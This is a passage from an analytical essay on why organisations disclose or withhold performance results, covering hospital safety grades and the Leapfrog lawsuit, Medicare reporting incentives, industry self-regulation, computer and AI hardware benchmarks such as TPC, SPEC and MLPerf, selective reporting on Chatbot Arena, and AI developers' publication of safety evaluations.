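| Intensive-care staffing | 5 |
| Hand hygiene | 15 |

These add up to 60 out of 400, while the average participant in spring 2025 scored 362. The four measures also counted for 31 per cent of a non-participant's grade, compared with 24 per cent of a participant's, because Leapfrog left three other survey measures out of the non-participant's grade and spread their weight over the rest.

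The earlier example, in which plans score from 0 to 100, buyers pay $1 a point and publishing costs $10 per customer, shows why the choice of imputed score matters. Suppose that a rating body gives every silent plan a score of d, and buyers believe it. A plan with score t keeps t − 10 if it publishes and gets d if it doesn't, so it publishes when:

t > d + 10

| Imputed score (d) | Plans that publish | Share of plans | True average of silent plans |
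| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Those above 60 | 40% | 30 |
| 10 | Those above 20 | 80% | 10 |
| 5 | Those above 15 | 85% | 7.5 |

A seemingly neutral default of 50 overrates the silent plans by 20 points. It also stops the unravelling at the first step, because buyers never come to think worse of plans that stay silent. A default of 10 matches the silent plans' average and gives the same threshold as fully sceptical buyers did in the original example. A default of 5 slightly underrates the silent plans, but leads a few more to publish.

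Leapfrog's old rule was probably more generous than the 50 in the table. Participants averaged about 90 out of 100 on the four measures in 2025. If earlier averages were similar, a hospital that didn't answer could get close to 90 on three of them. Leapfrog called this an undeserved benefit, which seems right for a hospital with poor scores. Under the new rule, nearly any hospital could expect to do better by answering.

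Still, most hospitals took part under the old rule, and about a fifth stayed out under the new one, so the imputed score was not their only consideration. It is also unclear how many hospitals joined because of the new rule. Participation rose from 73 to 79 per cent after the change, but it had been 64 per cent in 2023. If the 73 per cent is for 2024, more than half of the rise since 2023 came before hospitals saw any grades under the new rule, although some may have joined because they had heard about it.

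Leapfrog stopped grading non-participants in May 2026 after a court ruling, but participation still reached a record that summer. Hospitals may have expected the penalty for not participating to return, because Leapfrog was appealing against the ruling and had promised a new method.

### The fairness objection in court

Five Florida hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare, a for-profit chain, stopped answering the survey during the Covid-19 pandemic. In spring 2024 Leapfrog gave three of them a C and two a D. That autumn, under the new rule, three got an F and two got a D. The hospitals sued in April 2025. After a trial in January 2026, federal judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled in March that Leapfrog's grades for non-participants were unfair and deceptive under Florida's consumer-protection law.

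Leapfrog defended the low scores with a version of the unravelling argument, that hospitals stay silent to hide poor results. The judge was not persuaded, because Leapfrog had not analysed whether non-participants did worse on these measures, and the five hospitals had scored 370 out of 400 when they last took part, in 2021. He thought the work of taking part was enough to explain why they had stopped. Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, estimated it at two weeks of staff time.

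Which imputed score is fair depends on which side is right. In the example, a default of 10 is accurate only if the plans that do not report are those with low scores. If they do not report because they are short of staff, whatever their scores, their true average is 50 and the default is 40 points too low. The Midwestern study partly supports the hospitals, since it found no link between not reporting and worse outcomes after adjustment. But the 2021 scores do not show how well the five hospitals were doing in 2024, which only the hospitals could have measured.

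The trial did not settle how much the imputed scores had lowered the grades either. Leapfrog's expert removed the four measures from the calculation, and the hospitals' grades stayed just as poor. The hospitals' expert gave them average scores on all seven missing measures of procedure and reached a different conclusion. Leapfrog maintains in *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* (Binder, 2026) that the disputed rule probably made no difference to the overall grades. Middlebrooks thought it probably did, but he based his ruling mainly on what patients would believe when they saw a grade.

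Leapfrog displayed an imputed score on the same kind of gauge as a real one. A patient had to click on an individual measure to find the footnote, then look up the method in a long technical document. Marking those measures "declined to report", as Leapfrog already did elsewhere on its site, would have avoided this problem but put less pressure on hospitals.

Leapfrog's motives counted against it too. A member of its expert panel had described the rule in an email as a "backdoor approach to penalizing nonparticipation", although Binder told Bannow that the member supported the method at trial. Carol McLay, a former president of an infection-control association, saw a conflict of interest because Leapfrog makes money from hospitals that take part. Michael Millenson, a consultant, was more sympathetic, saying that in 40 years of research he had found that hospitals and doctors never considered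 any rating method fair.

Judge Middlebrooks ordered Leapfrog to withdraw the five hospitals' grades and send corrections to companies that had paid to use them. The ban covers only those hospitals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals* (2026), but in May Leapfrog left about 450 non-participants across the country ungraded. Middlebrooks refused in June to reconsider. WUSF's *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades* (2026) reports that Leapfrog filed its appeal brief in September, arguing that its grades are opinions protected by the First Amendment.

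Florida's attorney general opened a second case on 20 November 2026, while the appeal was still pending. *Florida Sues Leapfrog Over 'Bogus' Grades Given West Boca, Delray Hospitals* (2026) sets out the state's allegations, which no court has yet tested. The state claims that Binder approved the new rule about two weeks after learning that Leapfrog was heading for a shortfall of roughly $540,000. It also claims that licences to advertise the grades, which cost $6,700 to $29,900 a year, brought in more than $4 million in fiscal 2025. If Leapfrog did change the rule for money, its incentives differed from those of the employers who founded it, who wanted accurate information about every hospital. A rating body that sells licences gains when more hospitals have good grades to advertise.

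### What Medicare bought with a small payment cut

Congress used Medicare payments to push hospitals to publish their results. In 2003 Medicare was working with hospital associations on a voluntary programme to publish ten measures of care for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, but only a few hundred hospitals took part at first. Congress then introduced pay-for-reporting in that year's Medicare Modernization Act. Hospitals that submitted the ten measures for publication got the full annual increase in their Medicare payment rates, whether their results were good or bad, while those that didn't submit them got an increase 0.4 percentage points smaller.

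About 98 per cent of eligible hospitals complied in the first year, although a hospital that received $50 million a year from Medicare for inpatient care would have lost only about $200,000 for not complying. Congress later raised the cut to 2 percentage points, which would have cost the same hospital about $1 million.

The cut did not apply to small rural hospitals that Medicare paid under a different system, and fewer than half of them reported in the first year. They also had fewer staff and fewer patients to report on, so the cut probably explains only part of the gap between them and other hospitals.

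In the example, suppose that a silent plan loses $p per customer and that buyers judge it by the true average of the silent plans. The threshold becomes:

t − 10 = t/2 − p, so t = 20 − 2p

A penalty of $5 halves the threshold from 20 to 10, and a penalty of $10 removes it. The penalty need not exceed the cost of publishing, because buyers already think poorly of organisations that don't publish. In practice buyers may be less sceptical than this, and a larger penalty may be necessary. Some hospices have withheld their data even though doing so cost them money.

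A payment cut also avoids the objection to Leapfrog's grades, because it doesn't give patients a judgement about the quality of a hospital that doesn't report. But few buyers could do the same. Medicare pays for a large part of most hospitals' work, while a single employer usually pays for very little.

Complying with Medicare's rules does not seem to have made hospitals keen to volunteer for more. Fewer than 4 per cent joined the voluntary period for hip and knee questionnaires described earlier.

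State governments can influence voluntary benchmarks indirectly. The Human Rights Campaign Foundation, an American LGBTQ rights organisation, runs the Healthcare Equality Index, which scores hospitals on their policies towards LGBTQ patients and staff. A state law against discrimination could make a good score easier to achieve, because hospitals there would already need some of those policies. In a state whose politicians oppose such policies, a hospital might worry more about publishing a high score than a low one. Differences in participation between states would still be hard to attribute to the law, because patients, staff and local employers also differ.

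### When peers have something to enforce

Pressure can also come from other organisations in the same field. The University of California's hospital in Davis received a D from Leapfrog. A doctor there blamed the grade mainly on the hospital's failure to take part in Leapfrog's survey, and testified that it took part after "peer pressure" from the university's other hospitals. As members of the same system, those hospitals had an unusually close interest in what it did.

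American nuclear power companies routinely put peer pressure on one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant, and the institute rates it from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual meeting, the chief executives learn how one another's plants scored. All the companies therefore adopt the benchmark, but they don't publish the results.

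Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains that nuclear companies cared about their rivals' plants because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and regulators against all of them. A chief executive with a poor rating therefore had to face peers whose businesses he was putting at risk and who knew enough about reactors to dismiss weak excuses.

Embarrassment was not always enough. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute criticised the management privately for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. The industry's mutual insurer added further pressure by considering the institute's ratings when it set premiums.

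American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the 1990s than in the early 1980s. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. Every plant belonged to it, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the federal regulator became stricter over the same period.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes of practice on issues such as pollution and emergency planning, and they reported their own progress to the association. Many chemical companies did not belong to the association and so stayed outside the programme, which means that participants can be compared with non-participants.

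Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government records of toxic emissions to compare members with non-members. Because emissions depend on a plant's size and what it makes, they estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, then measured how far each plant was above or below that level. Members tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same line of business. After the programme began, they improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly.

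King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. In the years they studied, the association did not require outside inspections, publish individual companies' results or expel members for poor performance. A dirty company could therefore join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change very little. In this respect, early membership of Responsible Care resembled total quality management at the hospitals that adopted it later, which gained approval without becoming more efficient.

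Both industries had suffered a disaster that damaged everyone's reputation, so a shared reputation alone cannot explain why the nuclear programme seems to have worked better. The nuclear companies also had inspectors who could contradict a plant's own account, chief executives who saw one another's ratings, an insurer that could charge a weak plant more, and a regulator that could close a plant. These pressures operated together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most or whether peer pressure would have worked without the regulator. None of them required the companies to publish their ratings, and keeping the ratings private may have made plant staff more candid with inspectors.

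## Which technology companies submit to common performance tests?

Rival computer makers set up shared tests in the 1980s because buyers had little reason to believe the figures in the makers' advertisements. Unlike the nuclear companies, which kept their ratings private, the computer makers wanted results they could publish.

In 1985 Jim Gray of Tandem Computers and some two dozen colleagues from other companies and universities proposed a common test for database systems in *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power*. The test imitated a bank recording deposits and withdrawals, and measured how many transactions a system could complete each second while answering 95 per cent of them within one second. Vendors adopted the test but dropped parts that slowed their systems. Some left out the tellers' terminals and the network connecting them, which raised their results and made them useless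 for comparison with rivals' results.

Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, persuaded eight companies to found the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988. In the same year, a few workstation makers founded SPEC, now the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, to create shared tests for processors. A vendor gains little by claiming its machine is fast if vendors of slow machines can make the same claim. Rivals could therefore agree on test rules while still competing on scores, but they did not require every vendor to have a score.

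### Audits, reviews and licences

The TPC requires an independent auditor to approve a result on its main database tests before the vendor publishes it. The vendor must also release a full report on the system, including its price, and other companies then have 60 days to challenge the result. The TPC also polices advertising, and in 2009 it fined Oracle $10,000 for advertisements that claimed a faster result than IBM's before Oracle had published one.

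In December 2010 Oracle set a record on TPC-C, a test of order processing, with a system priced at about $30 million. The record stood until 2019, when the Chinese company Ant Financial doubled Oracle's score with a database that few buyers outside China knew.

SPEC relies on review by its members more than on outside auditors. It sells its test programs, and anyone who follows the rules can run them and publish the results. Before SPEC posts a company's result on its website, a committee that includes the company's competitors reviews it. To claim an overall score, a company has to run every program in the suite, including the ones its processor runs badly.

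Many database licences forbid customers to publish performance tests without the vendor's permission. People in the industry call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s, he and his colleagues published tests of several databases, in which Oracle's did poorly. Oracle then added such a term to its licence, and other vendors copied it.

A DeWitt clause in effect lets a vendor decide whether its customers can publish benchmark results. A customer who finds a database slow can stop using it but can't publish the figures to warn other buyers. Such clauses are not always enforceable. In 2003 a New York court stopped the security company Network Associates from using a similar clause, after the state's attorney general argued that it misled customers about their rights.

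Competition can also lead companies to loosen licence terms that restrict publishing benchmark results. In November 2021 Databricks published an audited record on a TPC test of data analysis, and cited outside researchers who had found its system faster than Snowflake's. Snowflake, then better known in that market, disputed the comparison and published much better figures for its own system, without a TPC audit. Its founders said they did not want a benchmark war. Databricks dropped the DeWitt clause from its own licence the same month. A challenger with a good result has more reason to invite comparison than an established company already selling well.

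### How an MLPerf round works

MLPerf began in 2018 and applies the same idea to the chips and computers that run AI. It has two main parts. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a required quality. MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained model.

The required quality matters because a system can gain speed by calculating less precisely. Some recent chips can calculate with four-bit numbers, which is fast but introduces rounding errors. If those errors stop the model from reaching the target, the company has no valid result.

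Most companies enter MLPerf's Closed division, which requires everyone to use the same reference model. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, competed in the division's "Available" category, for hardware that customers can already buy or rent. A looser Open division allows more changes, and these can make a large difference. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, in which companies describe their own entries, reports that the server maker HPE cut the training time for one large model from 475 minutes to 50 on the same equipment by changing how the training was set up. A buyer would therefore learn very little about the hardware by comparing HPE's 50 minutes with a rival's Closed result.

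Training starts from random numbers, so the same system can take longer on one run than on another. MLPerf therefore requires several runs, discards the fastest and slowest, and averages the rest.

Companies submit their results and code to MLPerf by a common deadline, then spend several weeks checking one another's work. A company can withdraw a result until shortly before publication, after it has seen its rivals' submissions. Submission and publication are therefore separate decisions, as they are in HEDIS. Each company also chooses which tasks to enter, and skipping one carries no ranking penalty because MLPerf calculates no overall score.

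### Who has taken part

Only Google, Intel and NVIDIA published results in the first Training round, in December 2018. Participation has grown a good deal since:

| Round | Published | Organisations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training v0.5 | December 2018 | 3 |
| Training v5.0 | June 2025 | 20 |
| Inference v5.1 | September 2025 | 27 |
| Inference v6.0 | April 2026 | 24 |
| Training v6.0 | June 2026 | 24 |

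MLCommons (2025) called the 27 participants in September's MLPerf Inference round a record, but Kanter (2026), in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, also called 24 a record seven months later. David Kanter runs MLPerf, so he may have been counting differently, but the figures don't show that participation grew between those rounds.

The totals also obscure how few chip makers take part. In April 2022 John Russell of the trade publication HPCwire reported on a round that NVIDIA dominated, with a strong showing by Qualcomm, and asked in his headline, "Where's Everybody Else?" Analysts at the time mostly attributed the low participation to the effort required. A company has to adapt and tune its software for each task, and the engineers who can do this are usually the ones its customers need.

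MLCommons reported 201 results from 20 organisations in MLPerf Training v5.0. AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in AI chips, submitted to the Training benchmark for the first time. Most of the 20 were server makers and cloud companies using other companies' chips. Only AMD, Google and NVIDIA seem to have entered AI chips of their own design.

MLCommons (2026) lists 24 organisations for Training v6.0, four more than took part in v5.0. Google is one of them, but its description of its entry mentions NVLink, NVIDIA's technology for connecting chips, and not Google's own chips, called TPUs. Google apparently entered as an NVIDIA customer. If so, the number of companies entering their own AI chips fell from three to two between v5.0 and v6.0.

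Google's chips returned in Training v6.1, published on 16 November 2026. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports results for the newest chips from NVIDIA (Vera Rubin) and Google (Ironwood), and for several AMD chips. Amazon also designs AI chips and rents them out through its cloud, but it isn't in the lists for v5.0 or v6.0.

### Why some chip makers enter and others stay out

Companies rarely say why they stay out of a round of testing, so observers mostly infer the reasons from who entered and when. Three common explanations are that leaders enter to show their lead, that challengers enter once they can match the leader, and that companies with their own clouds have less need to enter.

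NVIDIA enters these tests and publicises its results, as one would expect of a leader. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* advertises that the company's platform was the only one entered in all seven tests of MLPerf Training v6.0 and the fastest in each. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) reports that, by NVIDIA's own count, the company has won 291 times since 2018, nine times as often as all other submitters combined.

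The best-known business schools, by contrast, mostly left rankings off their websites. A school's reputation lasts for decades, but NVIDIA releases new chips so often that it regularly has something new to prove. NVIDIA (2026) used the v6.1 round to show that Vera Rubin was up to twice as fast as its previous generation. A time in minutes also shows the size of a lead, unlike a place on a list of 300 good schools.

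AMD's record broadly fits the idea that challengers wait until they can compete. It first entered MLPerf Inference in August 2024, on a single model, where its chip came within a few per cent of NVIDIA's H100. Its first Training results came in June 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports that AMD's newest chip matched NVIDIA's H200 on a popular test and concludes that AMD was about one generation behind. AMD seems to have submitted results once it was close enough to look like a serious alternative, evidently without waiting to match NVIDIA's best chip.

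AMD has also expanded its entries gradually. In Training v6.0 it included systems that spread the work over several servers, and AMD says that showing this is "essential for credibility", a rare case of a company giving its motive. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that AMD's chips appeared in a 512-chip system in September 2026. But AMD has avoided some of the largest models. In Inference v6.0 it submitted no results for DeepSeek-R1, the model on which NVIDIA reported its strongest results. A representative told taekim that AMD intended to submit DeepSeek results in future, but taekim's article, *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, gives no reason for the delay.

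AMD may have left that gap because it expected a poor comparison, or because its engineers didn't have time to prepare the test. It published its own figures for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, so it could run the model. That makes the first explanation slightly more likely, although tuning a system under MLPerf's rules takes more work than running a model for a blog post.

Waiting to submit until it can match the leader is risky for a company, because the leader keeps improving. In June 2026 CoreWeave trained the large model DeepSeek-V3 to the required quality in 2.02 minutes, using 8,192 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. In November Google did it in 1.70 minutes with the same number of its own chips. That was faster than CoreWeave's June result, but by then another GB300 system of the same size had reached 1.53 minutes.

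Google is the best test of the idea that companies with their own clouds have less need to enter. It mostly rents out its TPUs through Google Cloud, so it doesn't have to persuade server makers to buy them, and customers can rent a few to try them. taekim reports that Google entered a TPU in Inference v5.0 in April 2025 but not in v5.1 or v6.0, even though it was a founding member of MLCommons. Amazon's absence also fits this explanation.

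Google had its own cloud throughout, so that can't explain why it entered some rounds of MLPerf Training and not others. MLCommons' *New MLPerf Training v4.1 Benchmarks Highlight Industry’s Focus on New Systems* (2024) lists an entry for Google's Trillium chip before the chip was generally available, and Google entered Trillium again in v5.0 and Ironwood in v6.1. Perhaps Google enters when it has a result that might win customers from NVIDIA. Hardwareluxx notes that many AI companies now use TPUs as an alternative, so Google had more outside buyers to impress by late 2026 than it once did. Google hasn't explained its absences, so this is a guess.

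Google also has less at stake than NVIDIA in whose chips perform better, because it rents out both its own and NVIDIA's. Google says it published ten results in v6.1, six of them using NVIDIA chips.

Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips, also did not submit results to MLPerf Inference v6.0. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, has previously said that his engineers spend their time on customers' problems rather than on MLPerf. Submitting does take effort, especially for a company whose hardware differs so much from NVIDIA's, but a company that expected to do badly would have reason to give the same explanation.

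Buyers of AI chips may not punish this silence in the way unravelling predicts, even though they are often large companies with expert staff who can see exactly which tasks a chip maker has skipped. A company about to spend a billion dollars on chips can usually borrow some and run its own models on them, so it doesn't need to draw conclusions from MLPerf. A chip maker that sells mostly to such buyers may therefore lose little by staying out, whatever the public thinks.

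### Server makers are in a different position

Server makers like Dell can submit systems that use competing chips. In Training v6.0, Dell, Cisco, HPE and Giga Computing each entered servers with NVIDIA chips and servers with AMD chips, so they have results to show customers who prefer either brand.

Entering is also easier for companies that build servers around a popular chip, because much of the software already exists. Krai, a small British benchmarking company, based its v6.0 entry on code that NVIDIA had written for an earlier round, though it still had to adapt the code to the British supercomputer it was testing. The analysts' explanation from 2022, that MLPerf takes too much effort, therefore applies far more to companies with a new kind of chip than to these server builders.

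The benefit to a server maker is less obvious. AMD says that its partners' results in Training v6.0 were within 6 per cent of its own. If most servers with the same chip perform about equally, a good score won't distinguish one from another. It does show buyers that the server doesn't slow the chip down, and a missing result may look odd when ten competitors have one. Health plans in crowded markets were less inclined to disclose when their competitors did, but server makers may well be more inclined to publish when theirs do.

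Chip makers benefit from these entries too, since an independent company's result is more convincing than their own. In Inference v6.0, fourteen partners submitted results on NVIDIA's chips and nine on AMD's. These should not count as 23 independent decisions to take part, because some chip makers help their partners prepare. Lambda, another cloud company, says it worked with NVIDIA on its v6.0 entry. One company's policy may therefore have led to several entries.

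### Choosing the favourable tasks

Companies can choose which tasks to enter, so several can claim success in the same round. In Inference v6.0, NVIDIA promoted its DeepSeek-R1 results from a system with 288 chips. AMD compared single eight-chip servers on models where it did well, and Intel promoted chips for workstations. Even if all these claims were accurate, a buyer would still not know which company's chips were best for a particular job.

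AMD's and Google's chips cannot be compared using the Training v6.1 results. Google entered its TPUs in only two tests, pre-training DeepSeek-V3 and improving a model called Qwen3.5 by trial and error on coding tasks, and AMD entered neither. NVIDIA entered both, as well as tests that AMD entered, so its chips can be compared with either rival's.

Companies sometimes skip a test because it isn't relevant to their products or customers. Google said that in its v6.0 entry it "intentionally focused" on DeepSeek-V3 because its customers use models of that type. A company that makes workstation chips would learn little from a test designed for a data centre. But readers can't tell whether a company skipped a test because it was irrelevant or because it tried the test privately and disliked the result.

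Companies can also publish figures outside the benchmark. AMD announced a result, obtained after the Inference v6.0 deadline, in which its chip reached 108 per cent of the performance of NVIDIA's B200, but noted that MLCommons had not verified it. Companies can also influence what future rounds test. NVIDIA is helping to define MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark meant to measure how a service performs for real users. The Decoder points out that this suits NVIDIA, which recently launched a system designed for such work. The current tests leave out much of what users experience, so the proposal may also be useful to buyers.

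SPEC prevents some of this selection by requiring companies to run every program in a suite, but a company can still tune its software for one of them. SPEC's first suite, from 1989, included a program that multiplied large matrices. Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, were soon rearranging that calculation so well that the program ran several times faster, while the others improved much less. SPEC left the program out of its next suite.

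A more serious case came to light in early 2024. SPEC ruled that some versions of Intel's compiler contained an optimisation that relied on prior knowledge of one test program and its data, and was of little use for other software. It marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant, which in effect withdrew them. The program was one of ten in the suite's main test of integer calculations. SPEC combines the ten by multiplying their speeds and taking the tenth root, so if one program runs twice as fast and the others don't change, the overall score rises by:

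2^(1/10) − 1 = about 7 per cent

That could be enough to put one processor ahead of another. Most of the affected results came from server makers, who had used Intel's compiler as they normally would. They had run the full suite and passed review, but their results were still misleading because of a choice Intel had made.

### Choosing the best run

A company can also overstate its ability by taking the same test many times and publishing only the best score. Suppose an AI model has an even chance of answering any question correctly, and each test has 100 questions drawn at random. Its true ability is 50, but luck moves its score by about 5 points either way on a typical test. If its developer takes several tests and publishes the highest score, it can expect to publish roughly this:

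| Tests taken | Expected best score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 52.8 |
| 5 | 55.8 |
| 10 | 57.7 |
| 27 | 60.0 |

The model is the same in every row. Someone who sees only the published score of 60 cannot tell that the developer took 27 tests, and will think the model is better than a rival that scored 55 on its only test. MLPerf's rule of averaging several runs protects against this, as long as companies don't pick the best of several sets of runs.

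Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, scores them using votes from visitors, who ask a question and choose the better of two answers from unnamed models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025) argued that some developers could privately test several versions of a model before release and only had to list the one they chose in the public ranking. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4.

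To see how much luck could matter, the researchers had two identical copies of a model tested on the site. The copies scored 17 points apart. In a separate simulation, they estimated that testing ten versions could raise a developer's best score by about 100 points.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that its testing policy was public, that any developer could ask for private tests, and that the study contained factual errors. It also objected to the simulation. If a developer tests ten versions and releases the best one, that version may have scored higher because it really is better. And because visitors keep voting after the release, any advantage from luck should shrink.

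Both sides have a point, as a smaller example shows. Suppose ten versions differ in true quality by about 10 points either way, and luck moves each private score by another 10. The best-scoring version will appear about 22 points better than the average version, but half of that lead is luck. If the site then collects nine times as many votes on the released model as it did in private, and counts them all together, the part due to luck falls from 11 points to about 1. The real improvement remains, although a developer that could test only one version had no chance to find it.

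New votes correct the score only if the developer releases the same model that it tested. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on Chatbot Arena for a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, but released a different version for download. LMArena said that Meta had not followed its policy in the way it expected developers to, and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it placed 32nd.

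## Which AI developers publish their safety evaluations?

AI developers nearly always publish tests of what their models can do, but fewer publish tests of the harm those models could cause. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies and found that 12 had released capability results for their main model. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested the model's risks before release and published the results when it came out. The researchers suggest this is because good capability scores help to sell a model, while a published risk could help someone who later sues the company.

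### Scores for openness

The index covers foundation models, the large, general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. It has 100 indicators, from the sources of a model's training data to the company's policy on whistleblowers. A company gets a point if it discloses enough about an indicator, however good or bad the facts are. Five of the indicators concern risks:

| Company | Score out of 100 | Risk indicators met, out of 5 |
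| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 95 | 5 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 |
| Google | 41 | 1 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 |

A company's total score is a poor guide to what it discloses about safety. OpenAI came seventh overall but met as many risk indicators as AI21 Labs, which scored nearly twice as much in total. Writer met fewer risk indicators than either but came second overall, because it earned many of its points by disclosing computing power, costs and usage.

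A company can get full marks for risk without running the most important tests. IBM's risk results for one of its small Granite models cover seven kinds of harm, such as discrimination, violence and leaks of personal data. They are useful to a bank that wants to run a chatbot, but they don't show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. That question matters more for frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable available.

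The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023. Much of the fall comes from changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues made several others stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from about 55 to 49, while the four new ones averaged 21.5.

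Some of the decline was real, though. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name one in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data.

The share of contacted companies that submitted a report on themselves also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The researchers compiled reports on six companies from public sources, so these companies received scores even though they had not submitted reports. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

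### Why the largest developers scored alike

Five of the 13 companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all five finished in the middle, with scores from 31 to 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The history of the five companies' scores fits this explanation fairly well:

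| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 42 | 19 | 15 |

Amazon moved up from the bottom after one bad result, and Meta gave up a lead that apparently brought it little benefit. But unusually high and low scores often move towards the middle anyway, and the new indicators make 2025 hard to compare with earlier years.

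Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinated its members' disclosures, and Meta's record makes coordination unlikely. Meta and OpenAI had the same result on 66 of the 100 indicators, compared with about 56 expected by chance given their totals. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85, compared with about 51 expected by chance. Meta therefore reached a similar total largely by disclosing different things.

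Effort explains part of the difference in scores. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Four of the forum's members wrote their own, and Anthropic discussed its score with the researchers at length. This effort may be why the members scored higher than Mistral and xAI, but it can't explain why they scored so much lower than IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which also wrote their own reports. The members may have had more to protect. Google, for example, said that details of its computing power could reveal trade secrets.

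The sample is also small. Five companies drawn at random from 13 would fall within six consecutive places, as these five did, only about 3 per cent of the time. But the researchers compared the companies in seven ways, which makes one such pattern much less surprising. Their explanation is plausible, but the scores are not a strong test of it.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on how well they manage the risks of AI, as well as how much they disclose. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, whistleblowing and the harm that models already cause. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they knew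 best. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

Anthropic did best with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades are from the fourth edition, published in July 2026, and no newer one seems to have appeared by early December.

The institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would get a bad grade. The institute also sent each company a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, and those five took the top five places. Companies that care about safety may be more likely to answer, but answering also gives the panel more evidence and is itself one of the 37 indicators. xAI answered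 for the previous edition but not for this one, and its grade fell from a D to an F.

The institute's own views also affect the grades. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A reader who disagrees with that statement has reason to give the overall grades less weight.

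The grades for risk assessment are the most relevant to publication. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The other four failed. All five that passed had published results on whether their model could help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists probe what the model could do. xAI published scores for Grok 4.1 but didn't say what level of risk they indicated. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral reported nothing on biological or chemical weapons, and Z.ai gave no details.

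Z.ai published a score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in real software, and presented it as evidence of its model's ability. Anthropic used the same test to assess the risks of Claude Opus 4.7. A result like this becomes a safety evaluation only when the developer says how dangerous the measured ability is and what it will do about the danger.

Some developers publish results that look bad, unlike the health plans that withheld their low scores. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's biological capability as "High", the second most serious level in its framework. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model would pose a high biological and chemical risk without safeguards. Such results can also attract customers, because a model that could help a terrorist with virology could also help a drug company. Evidence that safeguards fail is more embarrassing because it lacks this advantage.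 In the 2025 transparency index, only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards worked.

### What ownership can and cannot explain

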